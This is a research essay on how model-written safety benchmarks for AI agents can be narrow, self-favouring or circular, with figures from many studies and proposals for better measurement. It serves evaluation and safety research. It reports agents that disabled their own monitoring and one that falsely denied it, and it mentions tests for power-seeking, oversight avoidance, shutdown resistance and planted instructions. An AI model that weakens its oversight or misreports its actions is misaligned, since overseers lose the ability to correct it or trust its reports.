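Five AI ethicists rated the risks for novelty and other qualities. On a five-point scale, risks from the best network scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from the single model. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia describe the single model's risks as plausible and serious but often generic. This is the most direct support for the third claim, but the scores cover only risks that matched one from the workshops, so a model got no credit for naming a harm that all 45 practitioners had missed.

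The roles made a large difference, and showed that language models could produce more than the generic list. A model playing a product manager suggested that the chatbot might not work with existing infrastructure, which got the lowest novelty score. The highest score went to a suggestion made in the role of a parent, that a child might rely on the chatbot too much and fail to develop real friendships. Researchers had already written about that harm, so a high score doesn't mean it was new to everyone.

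In a second experiment, 11 teams of young chatbot users brainstormed risks, five starting from a list by the practitioners and six from a list by the network of models. The teams with the models' list named more risks, including more indirect ones that follow from an earlier harm. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, since the models' list led people to think more broadly than the practitioners' list did.

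Familiar risks also belong in a benchmark. Forged invoices are a textbook case because criminals keep sending them, and a benchmark without them would be worse. Convergence on familiar risks becomes a problem when a tenth forged-invoice test takes the place of a test for a harm that the benchmark doesn't otherwise cover.

### Test questions by people and by models

A 2024 comparison looked at test questions instead of risk lists. It used Perez and colleagues' questionnaire on advanced AI risks, which has human-written and model-written questions in the same 16 categories. A model should score about the same on both sets if they measure the same thing equally well, but on average GPT-3.5's scores differed by 14 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories.

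The gap was largest in the power-seeking category. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Whether a reader judged the model cautious or dangerous would probably depend on which of these results they saw.

The questions themselves also differed. A linear classifier could separate the two sets of power-seeking questions by their embeddings with 99% accuracy, although the researchers found it hard to tell which set a single question came from. A language model's comparison of samples suggested that the sets differed in formality, readability, real-world context and topic.

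An early version of Claude from 2022 generated the original model-written questions. When the researchers generated new ones with a newer model, the average gap in scores shrank to 2–3 points and the separation fell to 70%. But this required extracting common topics from the human-written questions and telling the model to write about them. The researchers did not use those instructions for their final dataset because the human questions did not cover every topic of interest either.

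The human-written questions can't be assumed to be right where the two sets differ, because they had faults too, including missing questions or answer choices, wrong answer keys and irrelevant details that could sway the answer. GPT-4o mini graded both sets for quality on a scale of 1 to 10, giving the model-written questions an average of 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. The examples that AI researchers had written to guide the original generator also scored lower than the model-written questions, at 7.5. These differences might reflect a bias in the grader toward the way models write, though the 2024 team checked a sample of its grades and agreed with them.

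None of this shows that the model's questions were more repetitive, because a 99% separation is possible whether each set contains few different ideas or many. The comparison does show that changing the author can change a safety score a great deal, even within the same category. The comparison is weaker evidence about agents, because it comes from a questionnaire.

### The missing comparison for agents

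Most of the direct evidence on agents is about individual models repeating themselves. GPT-4o's first test cases for Agent-SafetyBench covered a narrow range of topics, and SIRAJ got more varied cases from GPT-5 by showing it the cases it had already written. *Who Tests the Testers?* goes further, saying that test cases written by prompting tend to cover obvious failures and miss rare ones, which is close to the third claim.

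No published study seems to have compared lists of agent harms from several current models with lists from several groups of people. Such a study could give every model and person the same description of the invoice agent and ask for the same number of harms. The human groups might be accountants, security engineers, office workers and the researchers who build benchmarks. The study would run each model many times, and judges who did not know the source of each harm would decide which harms were the same.

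The researchers could then calculate the effective number of harms for each model to see how much it repeats itself. To see whether the models agree unusually often, they could compare the overlap between models with the overlap between people from the same group and from different groups. They could also check how many of the shared harms already appear in published risk lists, to test whether these are textbook cases.

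Someone would need to supervise the people writing the human lists. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three of their prompts, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

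## Whether testing similar models against the list is circular

The third objection to model-written tests is that they are circular when the model that wrote the list of harms resembles the model being tested. Even a long and varied list can then give misleading scores. In Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1 both wrote and took the tests. *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, whose scenarios come mostly from GPT-5.4, tested GPT-4o-mini, which is from the same company.

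### The argument in premises

A model can represent a harm, in the sense used here, if it could describe that harm when asked. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A generator writes tests only for harms that it can represent.
2. Developers train models to avoid the harms that those models can represent.
3. Similar models can represent the same harms and have learned to avoid the same ones.
4. So a model that resembles the generator will do better on the generator's test than it would on all the relevant harms, and its score will overstate its safety.

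Gaps in the list are not enough to produce this result. Suppose the list contains a share *c* of the relevant harms. The agent acts safely in a share *s* of the cases about listed harms, and would act safely in a share *u* of cases about the omitted ones. If all harms matter equally, the agent's true safety is *cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*, but the test reports *s*. The difference is

overstatement = (1 − *c*)(*s* − *u*)

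If the list contains 80% of the harms and the agent acts safely in 60% of the listed cases but only 40% of the omitted ones, its score is 60% when its true rate is 56%. If the agent does equally well on both, the score is accurate even though the list is incomplete. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that training makes models safer on the harms they can describe than on other harms.

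### Four links

The circularity argument concerns what a test's author shares with the tested model. The author can also share something with the judge or the answer key, and a developer can train a model on the same risk categories that a benchmark uses. In an agent test, the answer key is whatever defines unsafe behaviour in advance, such as a rule, a list of forbidden tools or a written pass criterion.

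| Link | Example with the invoice agent | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Author and tested model | The generator writes only about forgeries that it would notice itself | A similar agent notices them too |
| Author and judge | The agent's reply to the forger reveals contract terms, and the judge overlooks this for the same reason the author did | An unsafe run counts as safe |
| Author and answer key | The generator marks the payment tool as dangerous but not the email tool | A leak by email counts as safe |
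| Training and test categories | The developer trains the agent to avoid financial loss and data leaks, and the benchmark tests only those two | The score says little about other harms |

These links need different remedies. A human judge would probably notice the leaked contract terms but would not add a missing harm to the list.

### When a model takes its own test

The clearest measurements come from tests of ability, where people have already written good benchmarks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write questions in mathematics and language understanding, and used the human-written benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro as the standard. Raw scores on two tests are hard to compare, because one test may be harder. The researchers therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test, which gives a relative score. They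 then define

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-written test

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own test, where the reference models average 0.70, and 0.75 on the human-written test, where they average 0.72. Its relative scores are 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 (14% above average) on its own test and 0.75/0.72 = 1.04 (4% above average) on the human-written one, so its self-bias is about 0.10.

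The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time to find out where the bias came from.

| Source of bias | What the test combined | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The model's own questions, with outside wording and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
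| Language style | Human-written questions and answers, in the model's wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Most of the bias came from wrong labels. If a model makes a mistake in the answer key and repeats it on the test, its wrong answer counts as right. The figures for the three sources of bias add up to more than the total, so the sources probably overlap. The outside wording and answers also came from another model, o3-mini, because human annotation would have cost too much.

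The figure for question domain is the most relevant to harm lists because it measures whether a model chooses topics that suit it. That effect was small. If it is also small in agent tests, a builder could remove most of the self-bias by having someone else write the pass criteria, without changing the list. But mathematics has a fairly settled range of topics, and a model has more freedom to leave things out when it lists harms.

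Human-written tests have their own bias. Some models seemed to do worse on all the model-written tests than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues traced the gap to the human-written tests, which had leaked into those models' training data and raised their scores.

### Mixing several generators

The same researchers also tried to reduce the bias by having several generators pool their topics, paraphrase each other's questions and help correct each other's answers. The final benchmark mixes their questions, taking more from the generators whose results agree best with the combined results. Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, this reduced the average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement.

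Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing questions written by different models. In mathematics, with one of the two ways of writing questions, the exchanges between generators lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the questions in equal parts then lowered it to 0.022, and the unequal weights lowered it to 0.014. Much of the reduction from mixing is dilution, because when three models contribute equally, each writes only a third of the test.

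A benchmark builder could mix harm lists from several generators in the same way, but weighting them unequally would be risky. Suppose only one generator writes cases about payroll files left in shared folders, and the agents that do well on those cases do badly on the others. The method would give that generator less weight because its results disagree with the rest, even though its cases test something the others omit. Mixing also can't add a harm that every generator left out.

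### Easier for every model

A model-written test can also be too easy for all models, whether or not it favours the model that wrote it. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests for *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. They then tested five models on the original and generated versions.

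On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions. GPT-4-Turbo rose from 59.3 to 81.8, and Llama-3.3-70B, from a different company, rose from 50.5 to 74.6. All five also answered more questions correctly on the generated version of CondaQA, though Llama gained only 0.4 points. Llama did worse on a stricter measure, which requires answering the same question correctly for four versions of a passage.

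Applying the self-bias formula to these scores, with the five models as the reference group, gives GPT-4-Turbo a self-bias of about 0.03 on DROP and −0.05 on CondaQA. Differences this small could be chance, but they suggest that the generated questions were easy for most models, and not especially for GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote them. This fits the findings of Yuan and colleagues, because having people answer the generated questions removed the largest source of self-bias.

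The generated version of CondaQA also changed the ranking. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the original questions and the highest on the generated ones.

Human review might not catch the problem. In a blind comparison of the two versions, 16 language-technology researchers often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely. Gill and colleagues think this was because the material was simpler. Reviewers of agent benchmarks such as Agent-SafetyBench mainly checked whether each case was valid, so they could have approved many whose traps were too obvious.

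Who writes the questions can also make a model look worse. Claude 3 Haiku seemed far more power-seeking on questions that an early version of Claude had written than on human-written ones.

### When the author is also the judge

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied what happens when one model both writes and grades a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is the best.

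| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues measure the bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Claude's bias is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

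The researchers then had a separate translation-scoring program grade the same kind of test, so each model only wrote the test. Claude's bias shrank to −0.09, Gemini's went from −0.26 to −0.12, and GPT-4.1's from −0.29 to −0.24. The biases from writing and grading therefore compound, though grading added little for GPT-4.1. These figures compare a model's rating of itself with two other models' ratings of it, so they don't show which model translated best.

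The authoring bias seems to come largely from repetitive writing. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained long runs of repeated phrases, and Gemini did better on these texts than the other models did. For all three models, the bias was smaller on the 50 most varied of 200 texts than on the 50 most repetitive. Claude's was −0.21 on the repetitive texts and 0.05 on the varied ones.

Bias was also much weaker when the models wrote in English, which is reassuring for agent tests in English. In translations from English into Aymara and Bemba, it stayed between −0.15 and 0.14. The researchers found the same pattern when the models wrote and graded general chatbot requests, except with GPT-4.1, whose bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba.

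*INFUSE* (2026) directly measured how much judges favour agents from their own model family. Three models from different companies judged the same 2,996 agent runs, in which outsiders had planted instructions in material the agent would read. Compared with the other two judges, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards agents from its own family than towards other agents. That is about a tenth of the spread between the tested models' scores, so it could reverse a close ranking but would not make a very unsafe agent look safe.

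Studies of other judges disagree. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. *RADAR* (2025) reports that judges miss more harmful answers from their own family, but *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test for chatbots, found no strong pattern of this kind. A builder can easily avoid the issue by following *CoEval* (2026), which excludes any judge made by the same company as the tested model.

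### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing a judge or generator from another company helps less if models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Coming from the same company raised the agreement by only about 2 points. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

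Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. The key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied it, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and lowered the scores of more accurate models, because it marked some of their correct answers as wrong. An agent test could have the same fault. If a generator overlooks the forged account number and writes that the agent must pay the invoice by Friday, a careful agent that holds the payment will fail.

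A panel of models may not solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If only one judge on a panel notices that an agent leaked contract terms, the others will outvote it.

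A builder could instead send every disagreement to a person. The three judges in *INFUSE* disagreed on 9.1% of the runs, or about 270, which a small team could read. But people would still miss the runs that all three judges got wrong. The evidence on shared mistakes comes from questions with one right answer, and models may share fewer omissions when they write open-ended lists of harms.

### One set of categories for training and testing

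A test can be circular even if different people built and graded it, if its categories match those used in training. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for improving a model's alignment, has the model write scenarios in 12 domains under three threat models: malicious users, malicious environments and misaligned models. Suppose a benchmark tested the improved model using the same three threat models. An agent that accidentally adds a zero to an honest invoice would not clearly fit any of them, because neither the user nor the environment is malicious and the agent is trying to do its job. This kind of mistake could be missing from both the training and the test.

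The rule used to select a test's questions can also build the effects of earlier training into the test. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on medical ethics in Japanese. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions, a second group of five answered them, and the researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of the second group refused. This rule removes questions that are not really harmful, but it also removes any harmful question that at least four of the five models answered, and a safety test needs those questions.

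Zhang and colleagues added the ten failure modes from Agent-SafetyBench, with examples, to the agents' instructions and told the agents to avoid them, a mild form of teaching to the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 59.4%, improved but stayed below 70%. Weaker models such as Qwen2.5-7B did not benefit. Telling agents about the failure modes therefore raised scores only moderately, although training agents to avoid them might have a larger effect.

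### Knowing about a harm and causing it anyway

Models often fail tests that they or related models helped to write, which is the best reply to the circularity argument. GPT-4o wrote more than half of the cases in Agent-SafetyBench, but it acted safely in only 44.2% of all cases and in 36.9% of those that involved tools. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the 16 agents at 59.8%, and the average was 38.5%. A smaller model trained on human labels judged the results, so GPT-4o did not grade itself.

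Those models date from 2024, but newer agents also fail model-written tests. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, from June 2026, 12 agents acted unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average.

These scores don't measure self-bias. The researchers told GPT-4o to write cases that would lead an agent into unsafe behaviour, so low scores were partly the aim, and GPT-4o might have done even worse on cases by another author. The published scores also combine GPT-4o's cases with those adapted from other sources. Comparing GPT-4o's score relative to other models on the two groups would give a rough estimate of its self-bias, though the groups differ in topic and difficulty.

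In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how a model can fail on a harm it can describe. They made three tests from each of 328 recorded runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important.

| Test | What the model receives | How it passes | Pass rate across models |
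|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | It says the action is risky | Above 98% |
| Identification | The full record of the run | It says the run is risky | 60.3–88.4% |
| Execution | The record up to the point before the risky action | It continues safely | 4.8–25.6% |

The models nearly always recognised the danger in a short description. But when they had to act, they avoided it in only about one in eight cases on average. This result contradicts a simple version of the premise that training makes models avoid the harms they can represent.

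The low execution scores don't measure how often agents act unsafely in general, because Tang and colleagues started with 934 runs and kept only those in which an agent had already acted riskily. Every case in the other two tests was also risky, so a model that called every case risky would have passed both.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence of the gap. A second copy of the same model used a short description of the situation to check each action before the agent carried it out. This raised GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test from 9.1% to 72.3%. General safety instructions alone raised it to 53.6%. The model evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it while working on the task. The result also suggests that a judge from the same family can still catch many of an agent's mistakes.

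Newer models still sometimes recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 variations of recorded agent runs. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27–40% when there was none and the agent had to stop, ask or suggest something else. Models that recognised the risk tended to act more safely, but recognising it did not guarantee safe action. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports a similar result for models from three open-weight families, whose safety judgements did not control which action they chose.

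### Harms that never enter the test

Low scores refute the claim that models always find model-written tests easy, but they give no information about harms missing from the list, because the agent is never tested on them.

The omissions may matter more as agents improve. Suppose again that a list contains 80% of the relevant harms. An agent acts safely in 45% of the listed cases and would do so in 40% of the omitted ones, so the score is only 1 point too high. After the developer trains the agent on the failures that the test exposed, it acts safely in 90% of the listed cases but would still do so in only 40% of the omitted ones. The agent is safer, but the score now overstates its safety by 10 points.

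Asking the generator for more cases may not add the harms missing from the list. When *Who Tests the Testers?* compared ways of writing tests for an email agent, plain prompting mostly repeated unsafe patterns in the existing benchmark.

### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured self-bias on a test of agent harms. The closest, JMedEthicBench, compared how models from three families handled conversations written by their own family and by others. Liu and colleagues adjusted the scores for each model's average and each question's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude models scored 1.1 points lower on conversations written by Claude.

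This is evidence against a large advantage for the model that wrote the test, but the Claude result may partly be a ceiling effect. Suppose Claude scores 9 on every conversation, while other models average 8 on the ones Claude wrote and 5 on the rest. Claude's lead is 1 point on its own conversations and 4 points on the others. After the adjustment, Claude seems to be at a disadvantage on its own test, although it behaved the same way throughout. The study also tested only chatbots, which could say something harmful but not take harmful actions.

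*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested agents with tools, but it measured whether they completed their tasks, not whether they caused harm. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 100 scenarios in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4 did worse on its own scenarios than on Gemini's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score also dropped, from 35% to 26%, so GPT-5.4's scenarios were probably harder in general. A test can be harder for every model and still favour the model that wrote it, so the self-bias formula uses relative scores.

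A crossed design would settle whether the testing is circular. Models from three companies and a team of people would each write cases from the same description of an agent and its tools. Agents from the same three companies would then run every case, and a judge model from each company would label every run. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) already uses a fully crossed design to measure whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. The agent study would add the source of each test case as another factor.

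With invented figures for two of the models, A and B, the share of safe runs might look like this:

| Tested model | Cases by A | Cases by B | Cases by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 58% | 62% |
| B | 60% | 64% | 60% |

A leads by 2 points on the human-written cases and by 10 on its own, so writing the test gives A an advantage of 8 points. B trails by 2 points on the human-written cases and leads by 6 on its own, so it also gains 8. Differences in difficulty largely cancel out because both models take the same cases.

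The same data could separate the other links:

- **The judge.** People label a random sample of runs without knowing which models wrote the case or acted as the agent. If A's advantage shrinks under their labels, part of it came from the judge.
- **The answer key.** Each generator writes pass criteria for the same human-written cases. The researchers then check whether a model does better under its own criteria.
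- **The categories.** The human team writes half of its cases from a standard list of risk categories and half from incidents that the list doesn't cover. If agents do worse on the second half, the standard categories may be flattering them, though those cases could also be harder for other reasons.

The study would have to be fairly large. With 200 cases per author, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8 points. With 1,000 per author, the three agents would complete 12,000 runs, fewer than half of the 25,728 in ForesightSafety-SAGE. Detecting an effect as small as the 2.4 points in *INFUSE* would take several thousand cases per author. The main expense would probably be the human-written cases, since people would have to write at least 1,000 of them without help from a model.

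## How to measure what a list leaves out

Scores give no information about missing harms, so researchers have to estimate the omissions another way. The simplest method is to count the risk categories that have at least one test case, but this reveals little because a broad category can cover almost anything.

### Labels and mechanisms

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of count for automated attacks on models. Its coverage score is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which at least one attack succeeds. Six successful attacks, one in each category, could therefore produce a full coverage score.

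Label coverage is the share of a benchmark's category names that have a test. Mechanism coverage is the share of distinct ways to cause harm that have a test. In the invoice example, a forged email and an extra zero are two mechanisms under one label, financial loss.

The survey of 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues published in May 2026 shows the difference. Their coverage matrix marks whether each benchmark mainly targets, touches on or ignores each of ten risk categories. At least three benchmarks mainly target each of the nine categories other than robustness. The table lists gaps that Li and colleagues found inside five of those nine.

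| Category | Benchmarks mainly about it | What they test little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | 9 | Errors that spread from one agent to the next |
| Memory and stored state | 7 | Safety instructions lost when software summarises older material |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | Deception in realistic deployment |
| Privacy | 6 | Privacy as a risk of its own, apart from injection or tool misuse |
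| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | Damage to digital services, as opposed to household hazards |

Six of the seven memory benchmarks are dedicated to that risk, and all six test what happens when harmful material gets into an agent's memory or its sources. None of the seven benchmarks under this label tests the accident described earlier, in which a routine summary drops a safety instruction.

The matrix depends mostly on the judgement of the survey's first author, who filled in the cells. Three language models then looked for mistakes. They suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the matrix's reliability because the models saw the existing answers.

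### A case from October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring around them. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Agent-SafetyBench has a risk category called "compromise availability", which Zhang and colleagues define as disrupting the normal working of applications or systems. The agents disrupted monitoring software, which is a system, so the label covers the case.

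Zhang and colleagues give a very different example for this category. A user asks an agent to shut down websites that have not updated their registration since 2022, and the agent also shuts down one that registered in 2024. That agent got a fact wrong, whereas the agents in October considered whether to keep the safeguards and then misjudged what they had permission to do. Telling an agent to check every registration date would prevent the website error but not the October failures. Visitors also soon notice that a website is down, while weaker monitoring makes the next harm harder to notice.

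One of the benchmark's ten failure modes, ignoring an implicit risk, comes closer. Its example is an agent that turns off all the fire alarms. An agent that has learned to leave fire alarms on might also leave its monitoring on, but it might not, because fire alarms don't supervise the agent. To find out whether the benchmark tests the October mechanism, someone would have to search all the cases for an agent with an ordinary reason to switch off its own supervision. Searching only the 250 availability cases could miss some, because each case has a single risk label even when several would fit.

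The survey's "autonomy and control" category fits better, because it includes the loss of human oversight. Its six benchmarks test for tendencies such as avoiding oversight, sabotage and resisting shutdown. It is less clear whether they would catch an agent that simply reads too much into a coding instruction. OpenAI has said that the behaviour may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence and that the company does not yet have a satisfying explanation for it. OpenAI is now developing tests for whether models tend to evade monitoring, which suggests that it did not consider its existing tests sufficient.

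One incident can show that a mechanism is missing from a list, but not how many others are missing with it.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists have a method, capture-recapture, for counting animals that they can't all catch. They mark the fish in a first catch, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The same calculation works for two lists of harms:

estimated total = (harms on list 1 × harms on list 2) / harms on both lists

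Suppose models A and B each list 40 harms for the invoice agent, and 32 appear on both lists. A's list then contains 80% of B's harms. If B's harms are a fair sample of all relevant harms, A's list also contains 80% of the total, which is therefore 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two lists contain 48 different harms, so about two are missing from both.

A group of office workers now writes a list of 30 harms, and 12 of them are also on model A's list. Model A has found 40% of the group's harms, so the estimated total is A's 40 harms divided by 0.4, or 100. The two lists contain 58 different harms, so about 42 are on neither. A's list looks 40% complete when compared with the group's list, although it looked 80% complete when compared with another model's.

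The first estimate is probably the worse one. The formula assumes that a harm on one list is no more likely than any other harm to be on the second list. This assumption fails when both models tend to name the same familiar risks. Suppose there are 100 relevant harms, 50 familiar and 50 obscure. Each model has an 80% chance of naming any familiar harm and never names an obscure one. Each list will then have about 40 harms, and the two will share about 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32. The estimate comes out at 50, which is the number of familiar harms alone. This can happen even if the models don't copy each other, because the same harms are easy for both to name.

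In this example, the office workers' list gives a correct estimate if the workers are equally likely to name any of the 100 harms. Real people also favour familiar risks, so even an estimate based on a human list may be too low.

The estimate can also be too high. If the workers wrote only about accounting mistakes and the model mostly about attacks, the lists might share just 3 harms, and the estimate would rise to 400. Mistakes in matching harms between the lists also distort the estimate. Missing 4 of the 12 matches would raise it from 100 to 150.

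More than two lists allow a more cautious calculation. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used one to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt they had not yet found. They collected the pieces from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from a program that improves prompts. The calculation depends on how many items turned up exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂):

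missing items = *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

Suppose ten lists contain 60 different harms, of which 20 appear on only one list and 9 on exactly two. The formula gives 20 × 19 / (2 × 10) = 19 missing harms, for a total of 79 harms. If many harms appear only once, the next list will probably add more.

Spangher and colleagues treat the result as a minimum and note that it applies only to the sources they used. Ten lists from language models would therefore give a rough minimum for what those models might eventually name.

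No published study seems to have used capture-recapture on lists of agent harms. Adding it to the comparison of models and groups of people proposed earlier would take little extra work, since both would use the same lists.

### SafeAudit: turning a benchmark into rules

*Who Tests the Testers?* (March 2026) presents SafeAudit, a system that uses a model to write new test cases for an existing benchmark's tools. It then checks whether lessons from the old cases would have prevented the failures in the new ones.

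The new cases start from sequences of tool calls. Slot-by-slot enumeration can cover every tool but not every sequence, because an agent with just ten tools has 1,000 possible sequences of three calls and 100,000 of five. SafeAudit therefore prompts a model for 25 patterns that a real user might trigger. Each consists of a user's goal, a chain of tool calls and the step where something goes wrong. These patterns are a model's selection from a much larger set, although the researchers call this step enumeration.

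In one pattern, a user asks an agent to forward the quarterly financial results to "the billing head". The agent searches its contacts and finds two people who fit, an employee and an outside contractor. It takes the first result and sends confidential figures to the contractor. Each call works as designed, but between the search and the sending, the agent treats an ambiguous result as a confirmed address.

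The model then turns each pattern into 20 test cases that vary the user, the business and the degree of delegation, for a total of 500 cases per environment. Some users sound rushed, and some have told the agent that it does not need to check with them.

Next, a model reads each case in the old benchmark and writes a rule beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" that would have prevented the failure. If the agent emailed the wrong John, the rule might require it to ask whenever several contacts share a name. A program picks a small set of rules that together make the old cases safe, and a person removes duplicates. The sets for GPT-4o-mini have 7 to 20 rules per environment.

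Finally, the researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, they rerun the new cases that are still unsafe and set aside any that have become safe. What remains at the end gives the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = new cases still unsafe under all the rules / all new cases

For Agent-SafetyBench's email tools, GPT-4o-mini was still unsafe in 56.4% of the 500 new cases, or 282, after receiving all 12 rules.

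The experiment covered three benchmarks with four environments each. Agent-SafetyBench tests everyday tasks, AgentHarm tests harmful requests, and ToolSafety tests the misuse of outside services. The researchers compared SafeAudit with an adapted version of SIRAJ and with a plain request for failure modes, with 500 cases per environment for each method. The table gives SafeAudit's uncovered rates in per cent, with SIRAJ's in brackets.

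| Benchmark | Environment | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Email | 56.4 (40.0) | 52.2 (43.4) | 27.8 (18.2) |
| | Health | 69.6 (21.8) | 62.0 (30.6) | 18.2 (16.4) |
| | Travel | 51.8 (46.4) | 63.2 (40.4) | 21.4 (17.2) |
| | Social media | 63.4 (24.2) | 58.8 (31.2) | 11.0 (6.4) |
| AgentHarm | Drugs | 18.6 (4.8) | 8.6 (10.4) | 12.2 (6.6) |
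| | Financial | 12.8 (11.9) | 8.0 (6.6) | 16.8 (8.2) |
| | Harassment | 14.2 (9.5) | 10.4 (5.2) | 12.2 (12.6) |
| | Social media | 18.0 (21.4) | 6.4 (4.4) | 19.6 (18.4) |
| ToolSafety | E-commerce | 58.2 (57.6) | 24.6 (12.6) | 29.8 (27.2) |
| | Web search | 41.6 (21.4) | 5.6 (6.8) | 10.2 (9.4) |
| | Utilities | 78.0 (58.2) | 30.2 (23.4) | 34.6 (50.0) |
| | Video | 62.2 (42.9) | 28.8 (18.0) | 14.4 (13.0) |

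SafeAudit beats the plain request in all 36 comparisons, and it beats SIRAJ in 31 of them. SIRAJ wins the other five, four by less than 4 points and one, Llama with ToolSafety's utilities, by 15.

The paper's main result is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. SafeAudit's average over the 36 results is 31%, but only 19 exceed 20%, and none of those is for AgentHarm. The percentages are also shares of the cases SafeAudit wrote, not of all unsafe patterns. A generator that wrote gentler cases would produce a lower rate for the same benchmark.

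SafeAudit's prompt instructs the model to maximise resistance to rules and to discard patterns that a simple rule would block. The published prompt for the plain request has no such instructions. Part of SafeAudit's lead may therefore come from these instructions rather than from the tool sequences.

### The plateau and the novelty figures

The researchers tested whether more test cases would keep exposing gaps, using one environment from Agent-SafetyBench and one from AgentHarm. They calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10 cases, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then levelled off, at a different value in each environment. They interpret this as gradual progress towards broader coverage.

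The uncovered rate can level off even while the generator is still producing new mechanisms. If half of all new cases stay unsafe, the rate will settle near 50% whether those cases contain fifty different mechanisms or the same one fifty times. A rising rate may only mean that the earlier cases were easier. To find out whether the generator was running out of new mechanisms, the researchers would have to plot the number of different mechanisms against the number of cases. Even a flat curve would show only that this generator had stopped producing new ones.

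In a separate analysis of novelty, GPT-5-mini sorted the cases by how the error arises (for example, from ambiguous or outdated information), where it occurs in the agent's work, and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. A case counts as novel if at least one of these three features is missing from the old benchmark. In one novel case, the agent replies to the correct invoice email but takes the payment link from another thread, although the user asked for the link from that email.

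The paper gives two different figures for novelty. Its introduction puts novel patterns at about 11%, without saying 11% of what. Its results show that, in most environments, more than half of the cases that stayed unsafe were novel. Both figures could be right if the 11% is a share of all generated cases, though this is a guess. For example, if 20% of all cases stayed unsafe and 55% of those were novel, then 11% of all cases (0.20 × 0.55) would be both unsafe and novel.

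Both depend on a generous definition of novelty. Five kinds of error can each occur in four places, which makes only 20 combinations. Once a benchmark covers most of them, a new case counts as novel mainly if a language model decides that its distinguishing detail is different, such as a person's role instead of their location.

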